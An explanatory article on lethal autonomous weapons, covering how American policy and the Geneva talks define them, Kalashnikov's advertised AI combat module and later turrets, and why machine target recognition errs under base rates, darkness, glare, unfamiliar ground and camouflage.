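# Lethal autonomous weapons: the Russian automated combat module and the debate over machines making targeting decisions

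## What an autonomous weapon is

On 5 July 2017 the Russian arms maker Kalashnikov announced a "fully automated combat module", a gun mount that the company said uses neural networks (software that learns from examples) to identify targets and make decisions. The Russian state news agency TASS quoted the company's director for communications, Sofiya Ivanova, as saying that Kalashnikov planned to demonstrate the module at the Army-2017 forum (*Kalashnikov gunmaker develops combat module based on artificial intelligence*, 2017).

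A combat module is a weapon mount with its own sensors and fire control, fitted to a vehicle or a fixed post, that needs no gunner inside. With an ordinary remote-controlled mount, a soldier sits somewhere safer, watches a screen and pulls the trigger. Kalashnikov was promising a module that would take over some of that soldier's work, and whether such a module is an autonomous weapon depends on how much it takes over. An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Diplomats at the United Nations use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Governments, companies and campaigners use these terms loosely, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 article in Just Security, an American journal of law and security policy, attributes much of the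 confusion in the debate to this loose usage.

### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the sequence from first sighting a target to destroying it the kill chain. Armies divide it in various ways, but this section uses six steps: find, identify, select, decide, fire and assess. The glossary of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), gives an unusually exact account of which steps a machine may perform while the human still counts as the one who picks the target. The right-hand column below follows that account.

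| Step | What happens | The machine's share when a human still picks the target |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors pick up an object that may be a target | May search for objects and track them |
| Identify | A human or a program works out what the object is: a tank or a tractor, a soldier or a farmer | May classify the object and alert the operator |
| Select | One object among those found becomes the one to attack | None: the operator keeps this step |
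| Decide | Someone commits to the attack | May rank targets that the operator has selected |
| Fire | The weapon shoots, or flies to its target | May time the shot and steer the munition |
| Assess | Someone checks the result and whether to shoot again | The glossary does not list this step |

The Pentagon defines target selection as the identification of a target "for engagement", so selecting a target includes deciding to attack it. This leaves the human with a single step and allows machines to do nearly everything before and after it.

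Engineers can automate the remaining steps too, and did so decades ago for some kinds of target. A machine "decides" by comparing its sensor data with a target profile, the set of signs, such as shape, heat or radar emission, that the weapon treats as a target. It fires if the match is good enough. A soldier might also notice that a tank is already burning, or that a bus has pulled up beside it. The machine takes such things into account only if its designers provided for them.

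### In, on and out of the loop

A gun turret on the fence of a military base might have a thermal camera, a machine gun and software that can recognise a human figure. The guard commander might control it with a three-position switch.

In the first position, the software scans the field, draws a box around a warm shape and sounds a buzzer in the guardroom. The gun fires at that shape only if a guard looks at the picture and presses a button. The guard is *in the loop*, meaning that a human must approve each attack.

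In the second position, the software picks a shape, aims, and starts a ten-second countdown on the guard's screen. The gun fires unless she presses a stop button in time, which she may not do if she is slow or busy with another alarm. She is *on the loop*, meaning that she can watch the machine and stop it, but it can fire without her approval.

In the third position, the turret fires without any input from the guardroom. It fires at anything its software takes for a human figure within the arc the commander set at dusk, until somebody turns it off. Humans are *out of the loop*, although a human chose the arc, the hours and the kind of target.

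The camera, gun and software are the same in all three switch positions. The positions differ in what the turret does when it receives no human command, which matters a good deal in war because the enemy is often blocking the signal. If an attacker jams the link to the guardroom, a turret switched to the first position stops shooting. A turret switched to the second keeps shooting and nobody can stop it, unless its designers made it hold fire whenever the link drops.

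Real weapons in effect have such switches. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", and Just Security says they can carry out a whole mission alone. Yet in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said that the operator must make the final call on each target, which puts the human in the loop. An outside observer could not tell from the drone's hardware which arrangement was in force.

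The language of the loop is more common among scholars and journalists than in American policy. Before the 2023 revision of the directive, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, noted that Defense Department policy never used the phrase "human in the loop" and did not ban autonomous weapons. The revision added neither the phrase nor a ban. The department has its own three categories. A *semi-autonomous* weapon roughly matches the turret in its first position, and an *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon roughly matches it in its second. The broader term *autonomous weapon system* covers the second and third positions.

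### Moving alone and choosing targets alone

Manufacturers at trade shows often use "autonomous" to describe how a machine moves. A robotic vehicle may follow a road, avoid a ditch and return after losing its radio link, all without a driver, but fire only when a soldier far away presses a button. Under the definitions that governments use, that vehicle is not an autonomous weapon. The turret on the fence is an autonomous weapon when its switch is in the third position, even though it cannot move from its place.

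The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, likewise counts a weapon as autonomous only if it selects targets independently. This excludes uncrewed drones and "fire-and-forget" bombs. It also excludes loitering munitions (drones that wait over an area and destroy themselves in hitting a target) if a person has picked the target beforehand. Some of these munitions have terminal guidance, which steers them automatically during the last part of the flight. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a target the operator had selected even after the data link failed.

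Mobility makes autonomous targeting harder to predict, although mobility alone does not make a weapon autonomous. A fixed turret attacks within an arc that its owners can inspect on foot. A vehicle or drone that both moves and selects targets autonomously carries its target profile into places that nobody has looked at that day, and may stay there for hours.

### The law and the talks in Geneva

International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the laws of war, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may use force and whom they may attack. Three of its duties often come up in debates about autonomous weapons. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. The duty of precautions requires those who plan an attack to take feasible steps beforehand to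 spare civilians. These duties apply to states and people, whatever weapon they use.

States have also made treaties about particular weapons. One is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), concluded in Geneva in 1980 and in force since 1983. It aims to ban or restrict weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. The convention is a framework, with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. By March 2025 it had 128 parties, including Russia, Ukraine and Israel.

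The parties first took up autonomous weapons in 2013 and held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Any party may attend, and the group decides by consensus, so one government can block a result. Since 2024 the group has worked from a "rolling text", the chair's successive drafts of possible international rules.

### Two definitions compared

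The American definition is the older one. In November 2012, the Federation of American Scientists reported on the first version of the directive and quoted it as covering any weapon system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets" with no further action by a "human operator". The 2023 version drops the word "human". The change does not seem to affect the meaning, since the glossary defines an operator as a person, and Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that the revision preserved the old definition.

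The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, characterizes a LAWS as an integrated combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The group had agreed to this only provisionally, on the understanding that nothing was settled until everything was. The sentence it agreed on in September 2026 keeps the three verbs and adds that the system engages its target "with force".

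The American and GGE definitions look nearly the same but differ in their details. Both define an autonomous weapon by what the human does, and neither mentions artificial intelligence, learning or any particular technology.

The most important of these is a clause in the rolling text that counts a weapon as a LAWS even when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. Every autonomous weapon needs someone to set them, as when the guard commander told the turret to shoot at human figures within a certain arc. Without the clause, a government could argue that the rules did not cover its weapon because an officer had instructed it to attack tanks in a particular valley until noon. Some governments have wanted a much narrower category. France has described a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own rules of operation beyond the framework its users set, and hardly any existing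 weapon would meet that test.

American policy reaches a similar result through the idea of a "specific target group". A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Selecting a type of target, such as a model of tank, is not enough. Under the Pentagon's terms, a drone sent to hit any tank of that model in a valley is therefore an autonomous weapon.

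The boundary is not always clear. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search for individual tanks nearby, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander selected or selecting their own targets. The directive does not specify how close together targets must stay, or for how long, to count as a group.

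Homing missiles raise a similar problem. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous when the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker, once it switches on, will detect only the targets the crew selected. By this reasoning, the same missile would no longer be semi-autonomous if a crew fired it into an area where they had seen no targets and let it attack whatever it detected.

The directive is more explicit about supervised weapons than the rolling text. It states that a weapon is autonomous if it needs no further input to attack, even if an operator can override it, so the turret with the countdown qualifies. The rolling text contains no such statement. Its wording probably covers the turret too, because the turret "can" do all three tasks without anyone intervening, but a government that wanted to exempt supervised weapons could argue that the text doesn't cover them.

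The word "can" in both definitions also leaves unclear whether a weapon able to attack alone counts as autonomous if its owners never let it. Just Security treats the owners' choice as part of what makes a weapon autonomous. The Pentagon's review rules lean towards capability, since they apply to any weapon with an autonomous mode, even one that also has a semi-autonomous mode. Capability seems the safer test for an international rule, because outsiders cannot inspect the owners' choice and an army can reverse it quickly.

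### Mines, ship guns and the Harpy

Weapons that fire without a human pulling the trigger are much older than neural networks, and three of them show what the definitions include and exclude.

A land mine explodes under whoever steps on it, possibly years after a soldier laid it. Read literally, "once activated, can select and engage targets" comes close to describing it. The Pentagon avoids this problem by excluding mines from its directive, along with cyber capabilities and unguided munitions. The rolling text has no such list, though one clause allows for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later. Its verb "identify" may exclude land mines instead, because a pressure plate reacts to weight and cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, so one can fairly say that it identifies nothing. A naval mine that went off only at the engine noise of a certain class of ship would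 be harder to exclude on that ground.

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed in the 1970s to shoot down missiles just before they hit a ship. A missile flying at the speed of sound covers its final two kilometres in about six seconds, too little time for a sailor to approve each burst. Instead, the crew sets the targeting criteria, switches the gun to automatic and supervises it. This makes Phalanx an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in American terms. It also fits the GGE's characterization, which a weapon can meet even if its crew sets the criteria. Few people want to ban Phalanx, which shoots at incoming missiles over open water, for short periods, with a crew watching. The Pentagon exempts defensive weapons of this kind from the senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons.

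The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, is a loitering munition that flies over an area, searches for enemy radar emissions and dives onto a radar it detects. Its users choose the area and the kind of signal but not the particular radar, so Just Security calls it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The case for this is strong, because "any radar of this kind" describes a type of target, not a specific group. Harpy also fits the rolling text, which includes weapons used only to destroy objects, so a weapon need not be lethal to count as a LAWS under that text. Harpy's target profile is very simple, a radio signal that few civilian objects emit, and matching it requires no neural network. Both definitions put Harpy in the same category as a weapon that must recognise a soldier by sight, which is a far harder task.

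Software that directs other weapons is a newer test of these definitions. Armies already use decision-support systems, programs that propose or rank targets before a human orders the attack. These fall outside both definitions as long as a human actually selects the target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that such software will soon assign targets to drones without waiting for a human, and that the Pentagon should then treat the program itself as an autonomous weapon, regardless of which weapons it controls. The existing definitions may already cover this. A program that picks a target and sends a drone to hit it is, together with the drone, a combination of weapons and technology in the GGE's sense, even if the drone could not identify targets by itself.

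## The Kalashnikov combat module: what was announced and what was shown

Under either definition, Kalashnikov's module was an autonomous weapon only if it could choose a target and attack it without an operator. The company did not explicitly claim this in July 2017. TASS quoted Ivanova directly only on the coming "range of products based on neural networks" and the plan to show the module at Army-2017. The agency paraphrased the claim about identifying targets and making decisions, and did not explain what the module would decide. Those decisions could have been as limited as choosing which of two shapes to point a camera at.

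### July and August 2017

TASS ended its report with a sentence describing neural networks in general as quick learners that can draw on acquired experience. It did not attribute this to Ivanova or say it was true of the gun, but other outlets soon applied it to the gun. In Pakistan, The Express Tribune's *Makers of AK-47 assault rifle develops killer AI machines* (2017) said on 15 July that the module would "learn and make decisions on its own". Three days later, The National Interest's *The Company That Built the AK-47 Is Developing a Real Life 'Terminator'* (2017) described "robot guns that learn and kill all on their own".

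Defense One's *Russian Weapons Maker To Build AI-Directed Guns* reported that Ivanova also described a console that constantly processes images, a detail absent from TASS's English report. The article contrasted Russia with the United States, wrongly reporting that the Pentagon's 2012 directive forbade machines from taking lethal action without supervision. Kalashnikov did not answer Defense One's request for comment.

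Alexei Krivoruchko, Kalashnikov's director general, gave TASS an interview on 19 August. According to DefenseMirror's *Kalashnikov To Begin Production Of Combat Module Using Neural Network Technologies* (2017), he said that the module could go on any equipment and that he hoped serial production would begin the next year. He added that Kalashnikov could not show everything openly but was using the technology successfully. Within three days, TASS's *Russian defense chief tests new neural network-based combat module* reported him saying more definitely that the module "would go into serial production in 2018".

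That second report came from 22 August, the opening day of Army-2017, when Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defence minister, visited the Kalashnikov pavilion outside Moscow. TASS wrote that he "tested" the module and a new machine gun. It did not describe the test, but a minister trying equipment at a trade show is not a weapons trial.

Vladimir Dmitriev, Kalashnikov's deputy general director for marketing and sales, gave the fullest explanation at the forum. The Truth About Guns, an American gun blog, quoted him as saying that once the neural network understands that something is a potential target, it "can make a decision on how to act". The blog took this to mean that the turret could shoot with no human involved, which goes further than Dmitriev's words. It also quoted a statement that the turret could work "remotely by a human or independently", but didn't name the speaker, who may or may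 not have been Dmitriev.

### The gun and its sensors

Accounts of the gun conflict. Defense One estimated from a photograph that it fired rounds of about 25 mm. Military Review, a site that carries Russian military articles in rough translation and is not a strong source, listed a choice of a Kord heavy machine gun, a PK machine gun or two grenade launchers. The Kord fires 12.7 mm rounds and the PK 7.62 mm, so neither matches Defense One's estimate. Perhaps the mount took several weapons. The 2017 reports describe the console and its stream of images but include almost nothing else about sensors.

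Kalashnikov published much more detail in October 2018, when it presented an "automatic weapon control station" run by what it called combat artificial intelligence. MilitaryLeak's *Kalashnikov Automatic Fire-Control System* (2018) and Army Recognition carried almost identical text from the company. The station had a stabilised gun that could fire from a moving vehicle, optics in two spectral bands for day and night, a ballistic computer, and automatic tracking of targets on land, at sea and in the air. Army Recognition had photographed it mounted on the Soratnik, a tracked robotic vehicle, at the Army-2018 forum. RUSSOFT's *Russian AI robots and acoustic military tech* (2018), a repost of an article from the state-funded outlet Russia Beyond, gives the gun's calibre as 12.7 mm. The company's text does not mention the 2017 module, so the station may have been a later version of it or a separate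 product with similar software.

The 2018 text describes two modes. In the first, the station finds, highlights and tracks targets for an operator. In the second, the software works without an operator. It detects and recognises targets, ranks them, directs the tracker and "makes a decision about opening fire". The text therefore explicitly claims that the module is an autonomous weapon, like the guardroom turret with its switch in the third position. According to RUSSOFT, the operator could also turn off the AI functions and take manual control, and enemy targets would still appear on the monitor. It is unclear whether the operator could veto a single shot while leaving the AI on.

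### Recognising, learning and deciding to fire

Press reports tended to treat recognising objects, learning from experience and deciding to shoot as a single ability. A turret could have any one of these without the others, and the evidence for each is different.

The claim that the module recognised objects is plausible. Patrick Lin of California Polytechnic State University pointed out in VICE's *How Worried Should You Be About the AK-47 Company's New Killer Robots?* that neural networks already identified faces and other categories of things. He wanted to know what this one had been trained to recognise, since recognising a human is far simpler than recognising an armed adversary. Kalashnikov partly answered that question in its 2018 text, which claimed that the station could tell a person from a machine and exclude harmless objects, "for example, animals". The company told Russia Beyond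 that the software used a preinstalled database of how targets look, move and give off heat, which amounts to a set of target profiles.

Nothing in this suggests that the station could tell a soldier from a farmer. The company wrote of "threatening objects" without explaining what makes a person threatening. Treating every human figure as an intruder might be enough on a fenced perimeter where nobody should be, but not in a village. Kalashnikov also gave no error rates, so there is no way to know how often the station misclassified a person as a machine or an animal as a person, or at what distances and in what weather it did so.

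The claim about learning is the weakest. Every neural network learns during training, before anyone uses it, and TASS's general remark in 2017 claimed no more than that. In 2018 the company went further, saying that the AI "can be trained in the process" and telling Russia Beyond that self-learning algorithms constantly updated and extended the target database. It did not explain whether the turret did this by itself while on guard or engineers did it afterwards, and it published no demonstration of a turret improving with experience. If the turret did change its own target profiles on guard, an army ought to worry, because the turret in use would no longer be the one that had passed its acceptance tests.

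The evidence that the module can decide to fire on its own consists of Kalashnikov's statements and a promotional video. According to the company, the video shows the module scanning a sector, classifying what it finds as a person or a machine, calculating how many shots it needs, and then firing. Military.com ran it under the title *AI Machine Gun Destroys Targets on its Own*. The video cannot establish that nobody off camera pressed a button. The claim is technically plausible, though, because connecting a detector to a trigger is fairly simple. It is harder to make the system shoot only at the right targets.

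Peter Singer, who wrote a well-known book on military robotics, told VICE that the module was "without a doubt not" fully autonomous. He said so before the public showing and offered no evidence about the module itself, so his certainty deserves little more weight than the headlines he was correcting. In June 2018, C4ISRNET quoted a more useful standard from Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian military technology, who said the real proof would be public testing and evaluation by the Russian defence ministry. No results of such tests by the ministry or Kalashnikov are publicly known.

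### After 2018

There is no known public record of an order for the 2017 module or the 2018 station, or of serial production, exports or use in Ukraine. In the last status on record, from late October 2018, RUSSOFT reported that the manufacturer was still testing. Krivoruchko had hoped to start production that year. In 2017, Military Review had predicted more cautiously that the Russian army would first adopt remote-controlled modules while neural-network versions stayed on test ranges, possibly for many years.

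The lack of a record is weak evidence, because Russia keeps many arms contracts secret. The software may also have gone into other products under other names. Kalashnikov said in 2018 that it was compatible with all of the company's combat modules, and in November 2026 the company's head, Alan Lushnikov, said that many of its products already used AI. In *Лушников пообещал, что технология ИИ будет даже в автомате*, Olga Kondrateva (2026) quotes him promising that AI would reach the assault rifle too.

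Kalashnikov had bragged about the use of one of its attack drones in the war and had talked openly about its "fully automated combat module". In CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* (2022), Gregory Allen argued that the company would therefore have been unlikely to keep quiet if the drone had a working autonomous targeting system. By the same reasoning, Kalashnikov would probably have advertised any large sales of the module or its deployment to the front, as it has with a newer gun.

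### The Kalitka turret

Kalashnikov first showed a newer gun, the Kalitka-KA ("garden gate"), in public in September 2026, according to Lenta.ru's *Точность российской «Калитки» с ИИ оценили* (2026). It shoots at drones and carries a 7.62 mm machine gun, day cameras, a rangefinder and a thermal imager. Life.ru's *От пулемётов до ИИ* (2026) reported that it can be fixed in place or mounted on a pickup truck or a swamp vehicle, and that Russian forces already use it in the war zone to protect military sites. Neither report describes it as a descendant of the 2017 module.

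Slightly more is on record about the Kalitka turret's performance than about the older module's. At a firing range on 2 November 2026, it shot down a small piloted drone and a fixed-wing one. Anton Kazakov (2026), in *Умную турель "Калитка" показали в условиях, близких к боевым*, reports that it did so at 150 metres with a few short bursts. A soldier of Rosgvardia, Russia's national guard, has said that about ten shots are enough to destroy a target, but INFOX.ru's *Точность российской «Калитки» с ИИ оценили* (2026) notes that nobody has published independent tests of that figure.

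Russian reports differ on how much the Kalitka does by itself. Life.ru describes it as remotely controlled and Lenta.ru as semi-automatic. Another Lenta.ru article, *Названа особенность антидроновой «Калитки»* (2026), describes it as an automatic turret that can take target data from outside sources. Its users' accounts don't quite settle the question. The Rosgvardia soldier told Vadim Verpeta (2026), in *Соловьёв показал кадры российской турели с ИИ "Калитка"*, that the AI corrects the aim and the operator "fully controls" the device. Another user said in Kondrateva's *Боец Росгвардии рассказал о работе противодронного комплекса "Калитка"* (2026) that he enters the wind speed and air temperature, then switches on an "automatic mode" in which the machine calculates the ballistics. He described the work as split fifty-fifty with the robot.

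"Automatic" probably refers to the aiming, with a human still ordering the shot, though neither man said who fires. If so, the gun Kalashnikov has fielded is less autonomous than the one it advertised in 2018. Autonomy would also trouble people less in this job, because the targets are drones rather than people. Kalashnikov's competitors use equally ambiguous language. In November 2026 the tank maker Uralvagonzavod exhibited an anti-drone gun called Narval, which Lenta.ru's *«Уралвагонзавод» представил антидроновый «Нарвал» с ИИ* (2026) describes as both remotely controlled and run by artificial intelligence.

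### South Korea's SGR-A1

A similar dispute arose a decade before Kalashnikov's announcement. In 2006 the South Korean company Samsung Techwin unveiled the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that used cameras and software to detect and track intruders at the border with North Korea. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported in 2007 that the robot had an automatic mode in which it could decide to shoot, although a Samsung engineer told the magazine that a human should make that decision. In 2010 a company spokesman told the American military newspaper Stars and Stripes that the guns could not automatically fire at what they detected.

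Both accounts may have been accurate when given. Samsung could have built the mode and later removed it, or the South Korean army could have bought the gun without it. It is also possible that one account was wrong.

Reporters credited the SGR-A1 with more autonomy than its maker later admitted, whereas Kalashnikov itself boasted about its module and outside experts were doubtful. Both firms probably had commercial motives. A firm selling a border gun to a democratic government had reason to play down its ability to kill unaided, while Kalashnikov was trying to shed its image as a rifle maker. Neither firm's statements are good evidence of what its gun could do, and the gun's appearance would not have helped much either.

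### Why the operating mode does not show

When the operator of a remote-controlled turret presses the fire button, a signal goes to a computer in the turret, which closes a circuit that fires the gun. In an autonomous mode, the computer can close the circuit without waiting for that signal, and the barrel turns and fires in exactly the same way.

Kalashnikov advertised stations that could join a single network to guard a perimeter, so one person might control several guns from a distant room. An empty guardroom would therefore not prove that the guns were operating without human control.

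An inspector could test whether the turret can attack without an operator by jamming the radio link and moving a dummy past the gun. If the turret fired, that would be strong evidence that it can, provided it had no second, hidden link. If it did not fire, the inspector would know only that the autonomous mode was off during the test, and the owner could later switch it on or load different software.

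A buyer can find out more, because he can demand the manuals and source code and run his own trials. He would still have to check that the delivered turrets run the code he reviewed, and check again after every update. If the AI works with all of Kalashnikov's modules, as claimed, this is harder, since a mount sold as remote-controlled might become autonomous later with little or no change to its exterior.

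Human control would be easier to verify if the firing circuit had a physical break that only a person could close by hand, through wiring separate from the computer. An inspector could then trace the wires. But jamming would stop such a turret from firing, and the ability to keep firing despite jamming is a large part of what buyers of autonomous weapons are paying for.

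## How a machine selects a target, and how it errs

Before a turret fires without an operator, its software must determine from sensor data that a target is present. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019), a paper from a British group that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, describes every weapon of this kind as a process in which a sensor produces data, a machine analyses them, and the weapon applies force if the data match a target profile. In a typical anti-personnel mine, a spring does the analysis by giving way under anything heavier than about ten kilograms. A turret with a camera needs several programs for this, and each can go wrong.

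### From picture to shot

Suppose a man walks towards the turret on the fence at dusk. The thermal camera turns the scene into a grid of numbers, one for the warmth of each point. A detector searches the grid for patches that resemble the objects in its training images and draws a box around each. A classifier gives each box a label and a confidence score, such as "person, 0.91". Many current programs do both jobs in one pass. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, so that the turret follows one man instead of registering a new one in every frame, thirty times a second.

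The last program compares the track with the target profile. The profile might require the label "person", a position inside the arc that the commander set, and a confidence score above, say, 0.80. If the track meets all the conditions, the computer prompts the guard for permission, starts the countdown, or fires, depending on how the switch is set.

Later programs cannot recover what an earlier one lost. If the detector boxes 90% of the people in view, the classifier labels 90% of those correctly, and the tracker keeps hold of 90% of what remains, the turret follows about 73% of them. Designers can use tracking to filter out brief mistakes by requiring a label to hold for several frames, but this does little about mistakes with a lasting cause, such as a scarecrow that resembles a man in every frame.

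Humans do part of the selecting in advance, when they approve the target profile and set the threshold. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the law professor Aurel Sari uses two Israeli weapons to show how humans and machines share the selecting. Harpy compares the radar signals it receives with a library of hostile air-defence radars, and breaks off its dive if the radar stops transmitting. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, has a mode that compares its camera view with learned characteristics of a type of target. In Sari's view, the machine does more of the selecting in the second case, because it has to classify an object from features that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones.

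### Training and the confidence score

Engineers train a classifier on images that people have labelled. The network produces a label for each image, and a program measures the error and adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce it. After many rounds the network labels most of the training images correctly. Nobody has written a rule for what a tank looks like, so the network has learned whatever patterns separated the labels in those images, even if the patterns have nothing to do with tanks.

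Developers usually split the collection at random, train the network on one part and test it on the other, as *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes. This catches a network that has only memorised its examples, but it can't show how the network would perform in a valley or season missing from the collection.

Large training datasets can also be less varied than their size suggests. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) cites the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile with an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 frames. At ordinary video speeds, that is roughly four to nine hours of footage, in which neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

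The same arithmetic produces the confidence score, which reflects how strongly an image resembles the training examples that carried a certain label. A score of 0.91 doesn't mean a 91% chance of being right. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) set thresholds for three detectors of people in aerial photographs, choosing for each the setting that best balanced missed people against false alarms on clear images. For one set of photographs, this rule gave a threshold of 0.45 for one detector and 0.99 for another, so a score of 0.91 would count as a detection from the first but not from the second. Engineers can rescale the scores so that nine in ten objects scored 0.9 are labelled correctly, but the rescaling holds only in conditions like those in which they did it.

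Even a perfectly scaled score would not settle whether someone may be attacked, because "Person, 0.91" describes only the content of an image. Whether a person is a lawful target depends on what he is doing, which side he belongs to and whether he is still able to fight. The harm to people around him also matters. Sari argues that a machine matching sensor data to a profile performs part of the checking that the law requires of an attacker, by gathering information and assessing its reliability. The rest includes weighing civilian harm against military gain, which he notes is widely thought to be beyond current systems.

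### Twenty fighters among a thousand people

The share of alerts that are correct depends on how common targets are, as well as on the software. In a hypothetical example, a drone has 1,000 people in view, of whom 20 are fighters. Its software flags 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, so it classifies 95% of the people correctly. But it flags 19 fighters and 49 other people, which means only about 28% of its alerts are correct.

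The software flags 19 of the 20 fighters. It also flags 5% of the 980 people who are not fighters, which is 49 people. Of the 68 people flagged, 19, or 28%, are fighters. If the drone attacked everyone it flagged, most of its victims would not be fighters. A human who had to approve each attack would need to reject 49 of the 68 requests, despite automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

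The commander can raise the threshold. Suppose the software then flags 80% of the fighters and only 0.5% of the others.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged, of 20 | 19 | 16 |
| Others flagged, of 980 | 49 | about 5 |
| Share of flags that are right | 28% | about 77% |
| Fighters missed | 1 | 4 |

At the stricter setting, the machine wrongly selects about 44 fewer people but misses three more fighters. No setting of the software removes both kinds of error, and a commander whose troops are under fire will be tempted to lower the threshold.

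If *p* is the share of fighters in the crowd, *r* the share of fighters flagged and *f* the share of others flagged, the share of flags that are right is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). If fighters made up half of the crowd instead of 2%, the software at the looser threshold would flag 475 fighters and 25 others, and 95% of its flags would be right. An accuracy figure from a test range where half the dummies were "enemy" would therefore be badly misleading in a village where few people are fighters.

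A larger share of the software's flags are correct when the targets are tanks, mainly because few other vehicles look like one. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 vehicles are tanks and that the software flags 95% of the tanks but only 0.1% of the cars, buses and lorries. It flags 19 tanks and about one other vehicle, so 95% of its flags are right even though tanks are as rare here as the fighters were. The label is also more useful for judging whether an attack is lawful, since a tank is a military object wherever it stands, while a person's shape is almost no evidence of whether he is a fighter. But Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72, so recognising the model doesn't establish whose tank it is, and the label doesn't account for a family sheltering beside it.

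### Darkness, glare and unfamiliar ground

Error rates for target recognition hold only under conditions like those of the test. Arms makers rarely publish theirs, so most public evidence comes from detectors built for research, and much of it is discouraging.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani altered photographs from two search-and-rescue collections to imitate smoke, dust, flood water, rain, blur, glare and darkness, each at three strengths. They kept every threshold fixed, as a crew in flight would have to. The three detectors found between 74.5% and 89.1% of the people in the clear originals. When the images were darkened to the level of dim dusk, no detector found anybody in either collection. Simulated darkness might exaggerate the problem, so they also ran one detector on 300 real night images from drones, where it found 2 of 759 people. The change of scene may explain part of that failure,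 because the night images show lit city streets and the detector was trained on images of staged rescues.

By contrast, glare moderately reduced the number of objects the detectors found and also produced many false alarms. One detector's false alarms rose from 33 to 655 on the same set of scenes, and the share of its detections that were correct fell from 97% to 51%.

Missed people are harder to notice than false alarms, because the detector's output is the same whether it has missed everyone in a frame or the frame is empty. At a fence, a miss lets an intruder through. A miss would be more serious in a weapon that relied on the detector to check for civilians near a tank, since at night the check would find nobody every time, even if civilians were there. Thermal cameras depend much less on light, but they don't remove the wider problem. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle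 detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) notes that infrared drone images also vary substantially with place, weather, altitude and time of day.

A network can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images, then repeated the training with the vehicle blanked out of every image. The network trained only on the backgrounds was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing, because certain vehicles were imaged in certain surroundings.

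A network that relies on the background to recognize a vehicle fails when the surroundings change. When Shaya trained a network on two simple scenes, it correctly classified 96.8% of other images from those scenes, but only 22.8% of images from three new, more cluttered ones. Showing the network only the vehicle raised its accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had been causing some of the errors. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more.

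Another of Shaya's experiments is relevant to vehicles missing from a weapon's library. A vehicle's radar image changes with the radar's downward viewing angle. When most vehicle types had training images at the test angle and a few did not, the network recognised those few only 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had such images (in both cases the nearest training angle was 45 degrees away). It misclassified most images of the few as types that had training images at the test angle. A classifier that must choose from a fixed list cannot label a vehicle as "something else". The experiment used civilian vehicles from a research collection, but an army with good reference images of enemy lorries and poor ones of local farm lorries would run the same risk of misidentifying the farm lorries as enemy ones.

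Detectors trained on civilian images also perform poorly on military footage. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of public detectors on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. Several of the researchers work for arms companies such as Rheinmetall and Kongsberg. The detectors had to find people and vehicles, without distinguishing a tank from a van. They were scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding objects without raising false alarms. The best detector reached 29.3. On small objects filmed from the air, none exceeded 10 under a stricter rule for how accurately the detector must draw a box around each object. The scoring was sometimes harsh, for instance when it penalized a detector that found a tank but left its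 gun barrel outside the box. The researchers still concluded that detectors for military use need training on military images.

### Camouflage and decoys

Unlike the weather, an enemy will study the software and try to defeat it. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) measured how camouflage affects a detector of military vehicles. Working mainly at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, they trained it on 360 images of 15 kinds of uncamouflaged military vehicle. On a comparable scale of average precision, it scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on 303 real images of vehicles under branches, netting or special camouflage covers.

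Most of these images were close-ups in which the vehicle remained plainly visible, so the detector mainly had trouble telling one vehicle from another. Camouflage would probably hide some vehicles altogether from a drone at altitude. Adding artificially camouflaged images to the training set brought the score back up to 69.9 without reducing performance on uncamouflaged vehicles. This recovered less than half of the loss caused by camouflage, and it depended on the researchers knowing which kinds of camouflage to prepare for.

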